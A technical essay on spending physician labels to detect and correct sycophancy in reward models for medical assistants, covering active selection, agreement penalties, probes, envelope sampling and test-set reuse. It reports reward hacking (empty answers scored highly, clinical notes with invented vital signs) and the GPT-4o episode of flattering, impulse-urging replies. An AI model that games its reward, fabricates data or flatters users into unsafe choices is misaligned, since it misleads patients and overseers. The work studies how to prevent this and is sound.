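Active selection seemed to protect against collapse. In three of the twelve combinations of judge and assistant in the harmlessness tests, random selection lowered the assistant's average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 percentage points over three runs, while active selection lowered it by less than 1. The runs varied so much that each average probably reflects one very bad run out of three. Two of these cases involved Gemma 2B and one involved Llama 3.2 3B, so the problem was not confined to one model. All three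 involved either the weakest reward model or a specialised safety one. In one Gemma run, all 16 sampled answers were empty after 500 steps, yet the reward model still scored them higher than the original assistant's answers more than 70% of the time. A developer facing that kind of reward hacking should replace the reward model before working on how to choose labels.

Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds without it. That is a serious objection when an AI model supplies the labels for a cent each, but not when physicians do. If a cycle collects 64 labels, the batch size in these experiments, physicians would need 19 to 32 hours and would earn $2,240 to $4,800, so three extra minutes on a graphics processor would be negligible. Delay is a bigger problem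 for a developer, since no round can start until the physicians have finished the previous one.

The lack of improvement per label is harder to dismiss. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on small models with AI-supplied labels, and do not claim the result holds for much larger models. Their explanation is that an assistant's own answers already make a rich and relevant pool, so it is hard to choose a better sample than a random one.

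A general pool contains few prompts that could reveal sycophancy, though. Suppose that 2% of a developer's prompts come from users with a mistaken belief. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 20 useful items. If the developer first had a language model flag such prompts, and 60% of the flagged prompts were genuine, physicians labeling 1,000 of them would see about 600 useful items. This thirtyfold improvement requires knowing what kind of prompt to look for, but no measure of uncertainty. Within the filtered pool, random selection is a sensible default until another rule proves better.

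### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

Selection can also determine who labels a pair. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained a fast model to compare answers and sent the pairs it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower language model that reasons before giving a verdict. They measured uncertainty roughly by a pair's distance from the training examples. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for detecting reward models that favour style over substance, the fast model alone ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-R1 alone ranked 88.1%.

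| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most doubtful pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Referral by doubt beats random referral at every share, but the upper rows are the realistic ones for physicians. A thousand labels would cover 10% of the worked example's 10,000 pairs, and at that share the advantage is less than 2 percentage points. These figures include only the corrected verdicts. Retraining on them might also improve verdicts on other pairs.

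Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to human annotators, which would create a chain from reward model to LLM judge to physician. In an invented example, the reward model sends 2,000 of its 10,000 pairs to an LLM judge at a cent each, for a total of $20. If the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 300 of them, physicians could label those for $10,500 to $22,500, instead of $70,000 to $150,000 for all 2,000. The chain would save money wherever an LLM judge can handle most of the doubtful pairs. It would not correct pairs on which the reward model is confident but wrong, because those would never be sent to the judge.

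### When every model makes the same mistake

Sycophancy is especially likely to produce such pairs. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same comparisons from lay raters, who usually preferred the answer that agreed with the patient. In this invented example, a positive gap means the model prefers the first answer.

| First answer / second answer | Gaps from five reward models | Mean | Standard deviation |
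|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, stop your blood-pressure tablets / see the prescriber first | +1.9, +2.1, +2.0, +2.2, +1.8 | +2.0 | 0.14 |
| Warm version of sound advice / plain version of the same advice | +1.2, −0.9, +0.3, −1.4, +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.99 |
| Ibuprofen for back pain / paracetamol, for a patient with high blood pressure | −1.1, +1.0, −0.2, +1.3, −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.94 |

Every rule that prioritizes pairs by doubt would send the first pair to experts last, because the five reward models agree closely and the score gap is wide. A gap of 2 gives the dangerous answer an 88% chance of being preferred. Yet this is the pair where a physician would overturn the models' preference, and the one that would teach an assistant to be sycophantic.

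Adding more reward models trained on the same labels would not help. Such models disagree where the labels leave the better answer unclear, but here the labels consistently favour the wrong answer. Reward models built from different language models and trained on different people's judgements would be more likely to disagree, unless those people also preferred answers that agreed with them.

Zhao and Jun's rule fails here for a similar reason. Their proof assumes that every label reflects the true preferences, with only random noise added. In the worked example, the estimated gap in favour of agreement from 10,000 lay comparisons is 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.45. Because the interval excludes zero, someone following the rule would treat the question as settled and use the labels elsewhere.

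A plain near-tie rule would do better on those numbers, because lay raters who choose agreement 60% of the time are quite divided. The entropy at p = 60% is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1. But the 60% is an average over different mistakes. Raters might see through a crude error but endorse a plausible one 90% of the time. The entropy at 90% is only 0.47 bits, so pairs with more persuasive mistakes would fall further down the queue for expert labels.

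Wide-gap rules like Melikidze and colleagues' have an advantage here because they might well select the blood-pressure pair, where the physician's label would contradict the reward model's confident prediction. With a gap of 2 in the wrong direction, the Bradley-Terry loss is 2.13, compared with 0.69 for a tie and 0.13 for a confident prediction that the label confirms. The reversed label therefore has a large effect on the reward model's training. However, most wide gaps in a medical dataset presumably favor the right response, and physicians would spend much of their time confirming them.

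### Finding errors that nobody disputes

A more targeted test is to reverse the user's stated opinion and see whether the reward model changes its verdict. In the original prompt, the patient says that she plans to stop her tablets. In the reversed version, she wants to keep taking them, but her sister thinks she can stop. Her readings, her tablets and the two candidate answers stay the same. The developer then calculates

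change = gap when she wants to stop − gap when she wants to continue

where each gap is the score for "you can stop" minus the score for "see the prescriber first". If the gap is +2.0 in the original and −1.5 in the reversed version, the change is 3.5. The medical facts have not changed, so the reward model must be responding to what the patient wants to hear. All five models could do this in perfect unison and the pair would still go to the top of the list. As with variance, the test has to compare gaps and not raw scores.

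The answers need careful wording, because one that opens with "Great plan!" makes no sense when the plan belongs to her sister. Some change in the gap is also legitimate, because a patient who already doubts her sister needs less persuading. The test also misses medical errors that don't depend on the user's opinion. A reward model that wrongly treats the tablets as unnecessary, for example, might give gaps of +2.0 and +1.9. Physicians still have to say which answer is right. But at a cent for each rewritten prompt, the developer could screen all 10,000 pairs for about $100, less than the price of three physician labels. The active-learning studies above did not test this rule, so a developer should first compare it with random selection on a small batch.

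*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to find confident errors, using mathematics and physics questions. The model answered each question eight times, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In each round, the researchers sent 300 questions to GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers. They sent some questions on which the model contradicted itself and some on which it was consistent, choosing the consistent ones that were least similar to questions it had already answered correctly. Most active-learning methods would send only questions on which the model contradicted itself.

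In the final round with Llama 3 8B, 83 to 87% of the confident answers this method picked were wrong. Of the least consistent answers from the same group, 70 to 74% were wrong, and the share was far lower for random picks. These rates are less remarkable given that the model got only 14% of the competition mathematics questions and 16% of the physics questions right on the final tests. Grade-school mathematics is the fairer example, because the model scored 44% there overall and 83% of the selected answers were still wrong.

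Finding more errors did not clearly produce a better model. Xu, Parmar and colleagues' full method scored 43.6% on grade-school mathematics, but it also trained on answers the model had labelled itself and on new questions the model had written. Without those additions, the method scored 36.4%, about the same as ordinary entropy selection (36.6%) and only slightly above random selection (34.6%).

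For sycophancy, it might make more sense to search near known errors than far from known successes. Once a physician has found that the reward model favours stopping blood-pressure tablets, the developer can look for pairs about stopping statins or antidepressants on which the model is confident. A second judge that works differently could also help. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built assesses the user's claim before the answer, so a conflict between its verdict and the reward model's may expose a pair on which all the reward models agree.

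None of these methods will find every kind of shared error, so some physician labels should go to pairs chosen at random. If physicians check 200 random pairs on which the models are confident and overturn none, the true error rate among such pairs is probably below 1.5%. If they overturn 20, confidence is a poor reason to skip a pair. Labels on doubtful pairs cannot supply this estimate, because errors are most likely in those pairs.

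### Is it an error or a matter of taste?

The second and third pairs in the table have almost the same standard deviation, but a physician's label is far more useful on the third. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some drugs that treat it. The reward models disagree because they did not learn this from the lay labels. A physician can settle the question with one label, which is also relevant to similar questions about painkillers.

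The two answers in the second pair give the same sound advice and differ only in warmth. A physician's training gives her preference between them no more authority than the patient's. At $35 to $75, her label is an expensive way to learn about tone. If physicians tend to prefer brisk answers, such labels could even do harm by teaching the reward model to penalise kindness along with flattery.

In other cases the raters disagree because the question is incomplete. Suppose a patient asks whether she can skip tonight's dose without naming the drug. One answer is yes, the other is no, and either could be right. Three physicians may well split two to one, and recording the majority would turn a guess about the missing drug into a training label. The useful response is to ask which drug she takes, and if neither answer does that, a physician should write one that does.

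Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge could remove it and aleatoric if it would remain anyway. Xu, Lu and colleagues refer pairs to the stronger judge only when the uncertainty is epistemic, on the grounds that a better judge cannot settle a question on which people simply differ. Near-tie rules do not make this distinction. If half of all readers prefer the warmer answer, p will stay close to 50% however many labels the developer buys, and the rule will keep selecting similar pairs. Variance between reward models is less prone to this problem, because with enough labels the models should all learn that the pair is a tie.

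Expert disagreement doesn't separate the two kinds either. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study split two to one on about 45% of items, and we can't tell from the split alone whether one of them made a mistake, preferred a different style or imagined a different patient. A better form would let physicians mark both answers as acceptable or both as wrong, or say what information is missing. These options would add little time to a label that already takes 18 minutes or more, and would keep people from mistaking a forced choice for a medical judgement.

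An LLM judge can do most of the sorting before physicians are involved. Suppose the 1,000 pairs with the most disagreement contain 300 medical errors, 500 differences of taste and 200 incomplete questions. Sending them all to physicians would cost $117 to $250 for each error found. For about $10, an LLM judge could first check whether the two answers in each pair give different medical advice. If this removed 400 of the taste pairs and wrongly discarded 30 of the errors, 570 pairs would remain, and each error would cost $74 to $158 to find. That saving justifies losing 30 errors, unless the judge tends to discard the same errors that the reward models get wrong. The developer can check for this by having physicians read a small random sample of the discarded pairs.

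## Can a few expert labels correct a reward model before training against it?

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a reward model's worst errors are the ones that give bad answers very high scores. If physicians can find those errors, the developer can correct the scores before the assistant learns from them. In principle this takes far fewer labels than outweighing 10,000 lay comparisons, because the labels only have to cover the answers that training would favour.

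### When more training means more sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the exact condition under which training makes an assistant more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user is mistaken. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the answer's score. If training runs to its optimum, then

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / mean of exp(βr)

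The covariance and the mean are taken over the answers the assistant gave before training, and β again measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises whenever agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(βr). As β grows, the few highest-scoring answers increasingly determine the covariance.

In an invented example, an assistant has only three possible replies to the patient who wants to stop her blood-pressure tablets.

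| Reply | Score | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: see the prescriber first | 0 | 90% | 92% | 62% | 0.4% |
| Curt agreement: yes, you can stop | −1 | 9% | 6% | 1% | below 0.01% |
| Flattering agreement: wonderful readings, trust your body | +2 | 1% | 3% | 37% | 99.6% |

The agreeing replies score −0.7 on average, worse than the correction, so light training reduces total agreement from 10% to about 8%. But heavy training raises it to almost 100%, and nearly all of that is the flattering reply, which the assistant originally gave 1% of the time.

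The paper's main measure, reward tilt, is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. Its sign predicts whether light training will push a model toward agreeing or correcting. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each factual question in a set where the user pushed for a wrong answer. Public reward models had a positive tilt on roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts.

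They then tested the prediction with best-of-N selection, in which an assistant writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, agreement with the user's mistake rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. They had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so the measurement carried over from one model to another. But the tilt is still an average, and in the three-reply example a developer who relied on a negative tilt would not have expected heavy training to go wrong.

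Measuring tilt takes little of the physicians' time. For each prompt, a physician decides whether the patient is mistaken, and software can then write and score 128 answers.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The correction that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a user's mistake. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

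λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. With only one answer of each kind, this is just the gap between their scores, so the reward model trained on the 10,000 lay comparisons would need a penalty of 0.41. The three-reply example would need 1.54 at a β of 5, despite its negative tilt. The paper proves that no other way of preventing the increase changes the trained assistant less.

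Like a neutral reward model, this penalty only stops sycophancy from getting worse. A penalty of 1 would reduce it, turning the gap from +0.41 to −0.59 and, at a β of 5, cutting agreement from 50% to 5%.

The same penalty could do a lot of damage on prompts where the user is right. Suppose the assistant agrees with 95% of correct patients, and the reward model favours agreement by 0.41 there too. If the developer penalised agreement on every prompt, the assistant would agree with correct patients only half the time. The developer therefore needs a way to detect mistaken users, but even a good detector wrongly flags many users when mistakes are rare. If 2% of prompts come from mistaken users, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, nearly three-quarters of the flagged prompts come from users who are right.

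Physicians' labels are useful here for fitting and checking the detector, but they have to cover many cases in which the patient is right. The paper did not train an assistant with its penalty. It warns that training against an imperfect detector may teach the assistant to exploit the detector's errors, for example by omitting information in a way that endorses a plan.

### Finding sycophancy inside the reward model

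Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They identified markers of sycophancy inside the reward model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They then subtracted a penalty from the reward when those markers appeared. Optimising against the corrected reward reduced sycophancy in several open models.

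A probe needs examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Many of these can be about facts that anyone can look up, so physicians need to label only the medical ones. The probe may learn to detect agreement in general, and the penalty would then also apply to agreeing with a user who is right.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this problem. It tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it on 24 to 63% of questions. The researchers then tried deleting the direction in the activations that corresponded to agreeing with the user, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. Papadatos and Freedman penalised a direction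 instead of deleting it, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a fall in sycophancy is an improvement only if agreement with correct users doesn't fall too.

Reward models can at least partly separate agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong. One Skywork reward model in the study sided with right users 96% of the time and wrong users 24% of the time, whereas a model from the Allen Institute for AI sided with right users 99.6% of the time and wrong users 58% of the time. A developer might gain more from choosing a better reward model than from correcting a bad one.

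Over-correction has already happened with another bias. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers curated their training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise length and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Similarly, correcting a reward model only on examples where the user is mistaken could teach it to penalise agreement even when the user is right.

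### Giving sycophancy its own weight

A rubric-based reward makes the incentive easier to see. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately graded behaviours. An LLM judge scores each answer on the relevant behaviours, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the initial weights to rankings made by the models they were going to train.

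The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could change Gemma's weight directly, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hard to find among billions of parameters.

In a test of the change, each model rated the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to written arguments.

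The judge's grading method also guards against over-correction that would penalize an assistant for agreeing with a user who is right. It compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scored whether the substance had changed. An assistant that agrees with a patient because she is right would give the same advice either way, so it isn't penalized. But opinions sometimes contain evidence. If a patient says she thinks her new tablets are making her dizzy, a good doctor's advice should change. The judge is supposed to keep relevant facts in the prompt when it removes the opinion, but deciding which facts are relevant may require a physician.

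No experts labelled anything in Gaebler and colleagues' study. A developer could use physicians to check the judge's sycophancy scores on medical answers. Such checks matter because, as the researchers point out, even a huge penalty will favour the more sycophantic answer if the judge mistakenly scores it as less sycophantic. The researchers trained on the best answers from a fixed pool, so the models could not invent new answers that exploited the judge.

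### Why a sample of ordinary answers misses the worst errors

All these penalties require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward model. Recalibration on expert labels can also find problems nobody has thought of, provided the experts see answers that reveal them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines how to choose those answers.

In their procedure, the developer draws n outputs from a distribution ρ and has experts score them. The developer then uses the labels to change the surrogate, for instance by rewriting an LLM judge's rubric, and trains the assistant against the corrected surrogate. Most developers would use the current assistant as ρ, so the experts would label answers it already gives (a base-model sample).

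The theory measures the result by regret, which is how much worse the trained assistant is than one trained directly on the experts' scores. Both are judged by the experts' scores minus a charge for drifting from the original assistant. If h is the expert's score for an output and r is the corrected surrogate's, then

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The last term is the variance of the surrogate's remaining error over outputs drawn from ρ. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every score would change nothing. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelling sample. This maximum covers training on the corrected scores, on the experts' scores, and on any blend of the two. If training could make an answer common but the sample almost never contains it, C is huge.

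In the three-reply example, suppose a physician would give the flattering reply −1, the same as the curt one, and agrees with the other scores. The reward model is then wrong by 3 points, but only on 1% of the assistant's current replies, so the variance of its error is just 0.09 and it looks accurate. If physicians label ten replies from the current assistant, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is the flattering one. Training at a β of 5 then raises that reply from 1% to 99.6%, so C is about 100 and the bound is about 22. The actual regret is about 1.9, so the bound is much too loose to predict the regret, but the developer can still use it to decide where to look for errors.

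### Looking where training will go

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the outputs to label from a distribution they call the envelope. Each output's probability in the envelope is proportional to the highest probability it could reach after training on any reward within a set distance of the current surrogate. They prove that, for that set of rewards, no other sampling distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor.

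The calculation starts from s, the probability of the output after training against the uncorrected surrogate. Before scaling, the envelope gives the output

s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−βσ)), where σ = min{M / √(s(1 − s)), S}

M and S limit the surrogate's average and maximum error, so σ is the largest error in an output's favour that the theory allows for. When βσ is large, even quite unlikely outputs get values near 1. With the settings from the paper's sycophancy test (M = 1.5 and S = 3), each of the three replies would make up about a third of the sample. The chance of missing the flattering reply in ten labels falls from 90% to 1.5%, and C falls from about 100 to 2.9.

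The developer trains a disposable copy of the assistant against the uncorrected surrogate and samples answers from that copy. The copy produces the answers that the surrogate overrates. The developer then keeps a random subset of the answers, with a higher chance of keeping those to which the copy assigned a low probability, and experts label that subset.

In parts of the sycophancy test, the last step would take around ten billion attempts to draw one usable answer. The researchers also describe training a model to produce envelope samples directly. This worked on small problems where they could list every output, but they have not shown that it scales to ordinary language models. The theory also assumes that the experts' scores lie within the set distance of the surrogate's, which a developer usually can't check.

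### The sycophancy test

The researchers tested the method on trivia questions in which the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistant, Qwen3.8-27B, could give only the correct answer or the user's. It had been given a fact that settled the question, so it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model with instructions to reward agreement. Optimising against that judge at a β of 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

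They then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every labelled answer and recalculated the result. The main test used 58 questions, which gave 116 answers to label. The middle column of the table shows a simpler alternative that labels answers drawn directly from the disposable copy.

| Labels collected | Base-model sample | Sample from the disposable copy | Envelope sample |
|---|---|---|---|
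| 64 draws | 37.4% | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| 256 draws | 33.5% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 58 distinct labels | 36.9% | 21.6% | 19.4% |
| Draws needed to label all 116 answers | more than 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |

After 256 draws, the envelope sample had brought the error below that of the untouched assistant, while the base-model sample had barely reduced it. But counting draws exaggerates the difference, because a developer would not pay a physician twice to judge the same answer. At 58 distinct labels, the envelope sample still had a large advantage, with an error of 19.4% against 36.9% for the base-model sample, but 19.4% is six times the untouched assistant's error.

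Base-model sampling did badly because the assistant erred only 3.1% of the time, so 256 draws contain about eight wrong answers, many of them repeats. But the assistant in the worked example agrees with mistaken users half the time, so an ordinary sample of its answers would give physicians plenty of sycophancy to correct. The envelope's advantage depends on bad answers being rare before training and common after it.

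The two-answer format also makes the envelope look more sophisticated than it is. With these settings, it chooses almost at random between the correct answer and the user's. A developer who already suspected sycophancy could label the user's answer to every question, and those 58 labels should repair nearly all the damage. The envelope is more useful when nobody knows what the bad answers look like.

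When the correction was incomplete, harder training also made the error worse. After 64 envelope draws, raising β from 4 to 8 increased the error from 20.3% to 47.3%, because the training exploited answers that the labels had missed. The researchers calculated these results from the formula for optimal training and did not update a model. Every user was wrong, so the test could not show whether a correction would make the assistant disagree needlessly.

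### Eight labelled clinical notes

The second experiment involved real training and free text. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a larger Qwen model scored them for completeness. The rubric gave credit for documented vital signs, which rewarded Qwen3-4B for making them up. In one appointment the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other measurements, and the larger model gave it full marks.

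For each sampling method, Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes and had another language model rewrite the rubric based on the labels. They then trained the note-writer against the new rubric, and repeated the process three times. The table shows the results after 128 training updates. Severe fabrication means at least three invented vital signs.

| Note-writer | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Severe fabrication |
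|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Trained after labelling a base-model sample | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Trained after labelling an envelope sample | 0.658 | 1.0% |

The results differ because of how the judge was instructed to score notes with invented vital signs. Under both rubrics, the judge was not to credit them, but the rubric based on ordinary notes called for a reduced or capped score, while the one based on envelope samples called for the lowest possible score. A handful of labels could have this effect because a rewritten rule applies to every future note, whereas the sycophancy test corrected only the labelled answers.

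At the prices in the first section, eight physician labels would cost $280 to $600, but no physicians took part in this experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra both supplied the labels and graded the final notes, so the experiment shows only that the correction worked by that model's grading. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were only three repetitions, and the 95% interval for the reduction in severe fabrication runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The corrected training avoided making the notes worse, but it hardly improved on the untrained model's quality.

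The simpler method, labelling notes from the disposable copy, did just as well. After 64 updates, severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes with base-model labels, 4 with envelope labels and 1 with disposable-copy labels. Of the 24 notes that each of the last two methods picked, 17 were the same. For a developer with a small budget, most of the benefit seems to come from labelling what a trained copy produces, with or without the envelope's reweighting.

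Sampling directly from the copy fails when some errors are much more overrated than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs, overrated to different degrees, the copy concentrated on the most overrated one. Labels on its answers fixed that error but barely changed the other three. Envelope sampling found all four and removed nearly all the regret within 64 labels. Sycophantic errors could easily follow this pattern. Physicians might correct answers that lavishly praise a patient for stopping tablets, but never see the subtler ones that respect the patient's choice and omit the danger.

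### Why corrections go stale

A corrected reward model is most reliable on answers like those the experts labelled. As training changes the assistant, it begins to write answers that the experts never labelled and the reward model was never trained on. In the blood-pressure example, the assistant might replace open praise, which now scores badly, with the remark that many people in the patient's position feel ready to stop. If the reward model scores that answer highly, training will make it more common, and the original labels will not prevent this.

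The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect labels on the latest assistant's answers, retrain the reward model and train the assistant again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. They used a large reward model instead of human labellers and trained much smaller reward models on its labels.

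In the first round, heavy training eventually pushed the assistant's true score below zero while the small reward model kept giving it high scores. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the two scores and kept the true score from collapsing. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

The researchers found it best to train each new reward model on the labels from every round so far, so physicians' earlier labels remain worth keeping after the assistant has changed. They also found it safest to restart the assistant from its original state in each round. When they continued from the latest version instead, an assistant that had learned to exploit the reward model often failed to recover, even after the reward model improved. A developer who discovers sycophancy late in training may therefore have to discard the trained assistant as well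 as correct the reward model.

### One batch of labels or several?

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues does not show that four rounds of 250 labels would beat a single round of 1,000. Every round added new labels, so the most successful reward model had learned from four times as many as the first. A fairer comparison is between the first reward model and the later ones that trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round. These later models still held up better under heavy training. Labels on a trained assistant's answers therefore seem to be more useful than the same number on the original assistant's, although earlier labels had helped to shape that trained assistant.

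Labelling answers from a disposable copy captures part of this advantage in a single batch. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe it as one step of iterated RLHF, since the copy shows which errors training would exploit before the real assistant learns to exploit them. A single batch is quicker and avoids calling the physicians back. But the copy shows the errors of the uncorrected reward model, and the corrected one may have others. The researchers leave repeated rounds of their method to future work.

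For the 1,000 labels in the worked example, two or three rounds are a reasonable compromise. With two rounds, the developer could use 500 labels on answers from a copy of the assistant trained against the lay reward model, correct the reward model, and train a second copy of the original assistant against the corrected version. The physicians would then look for sycophancy in the second copy's highest-scoring answers and, if they found a new kind, could use the remaining 500 labels on more examples of it. Each round needs its own training run, and both rounds should include patients who are right so that the physicians can also catch needless disagreement.

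## Why keep some expert labels out of training?

A developer who spends all 1,000 physician labels on correcting the reward model has no independent way to tell whether the resulting assistant is less sycophantic. The corrected reward model will probably score the assistant highly, because training pushed the assistant towards high scores. Users may like it too, but that is weak evidence, because Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic model based on good metrics, none of which measured sycophancy.

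### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

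Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Experienced staff also chatted with the model. The offline evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests specifically tracked it. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable test results, and it decided to launch.

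The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

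Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. The reporters also found that OpenAI was already developing a sycophancy test, and that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

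The episode shows that a developer can know about a risk and still release a model that has the problem, because no release test measures it. But a set of expert-labelled items might not have stopped the launch. Some of OpenAI's offline evaluations did test behaviour, and the results looked good. A test made of factual questions might have missed a model whose typical failure was telling someone that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI later restored. Comparing the new model with that version might therefore have shown only a modest increase in sycophancy.

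### Why a training label cannot also be a test

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a model's score on held-out items is a valid estimate of how it will do on new ones because the model is independent of those items. Once the items have influenced the model, it can score better on them than on new ones.

The trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues is an extreme example. Testing the corrected judge on the answers used to correct it would have found no errors, yet an assistant trained against that judge could still be wrong about 20% of the time. To a lesser degree, a reward model fitted to physicians' comparisons, or a rubric rewritten around them, also suits the labelled cases better than new ones.

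The developer therefore has to set aside the test items before training starts, and in whole cases. If the training data includes a question about stopping one statin and the test includes a reworded version about another statin, the two are not really independent. Leftover labels from active learning are a poor substitute, even if nobody trained on them, because they overrepresent doubtful pairs.

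A similar problem can arise with an automated scorer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score then fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same scorer graded the training and test replies. If it did, the score could have fallen partly because the model learned forms of sycophancy that the scorer misses. Early measurements on real traffic showed 69% less sycophancy in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users, so a real improvement is likely. But a scorer that misses some forms of sycophancy in test conversations would also miss them in real traffic.

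### How a test set wears out

Even labels kept out of training lose some of their value each time the developer uses them to choose between versions. Suppose that every version of an assistant has a true sycophancy rate of exactly 20% on items where the user is mistaken, and that the developer picks the version with the lowest measured rate on a physician-labelled test set. The table shows the winner's average measured rate on that set, assuming that the versions fail independently.

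| Versions tested | Winner's rate on 100 items | Winner's rate on 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 15% | 18% |
| 20 | 13% | 16% |
| 100 | 11% | 15% |

If a developer tested 20 versions of a model on the same 100 items and picked the one with the lowest sycophancy rate, it would report a fall from 20% to 13% even if every version's true rate were still 20%. On new items, that version's expected rate would be 20%.

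Luck also affects rankings on public leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The same study found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks. That is more than the 0.8 points by which a new leader typically beat the old one in 2025.

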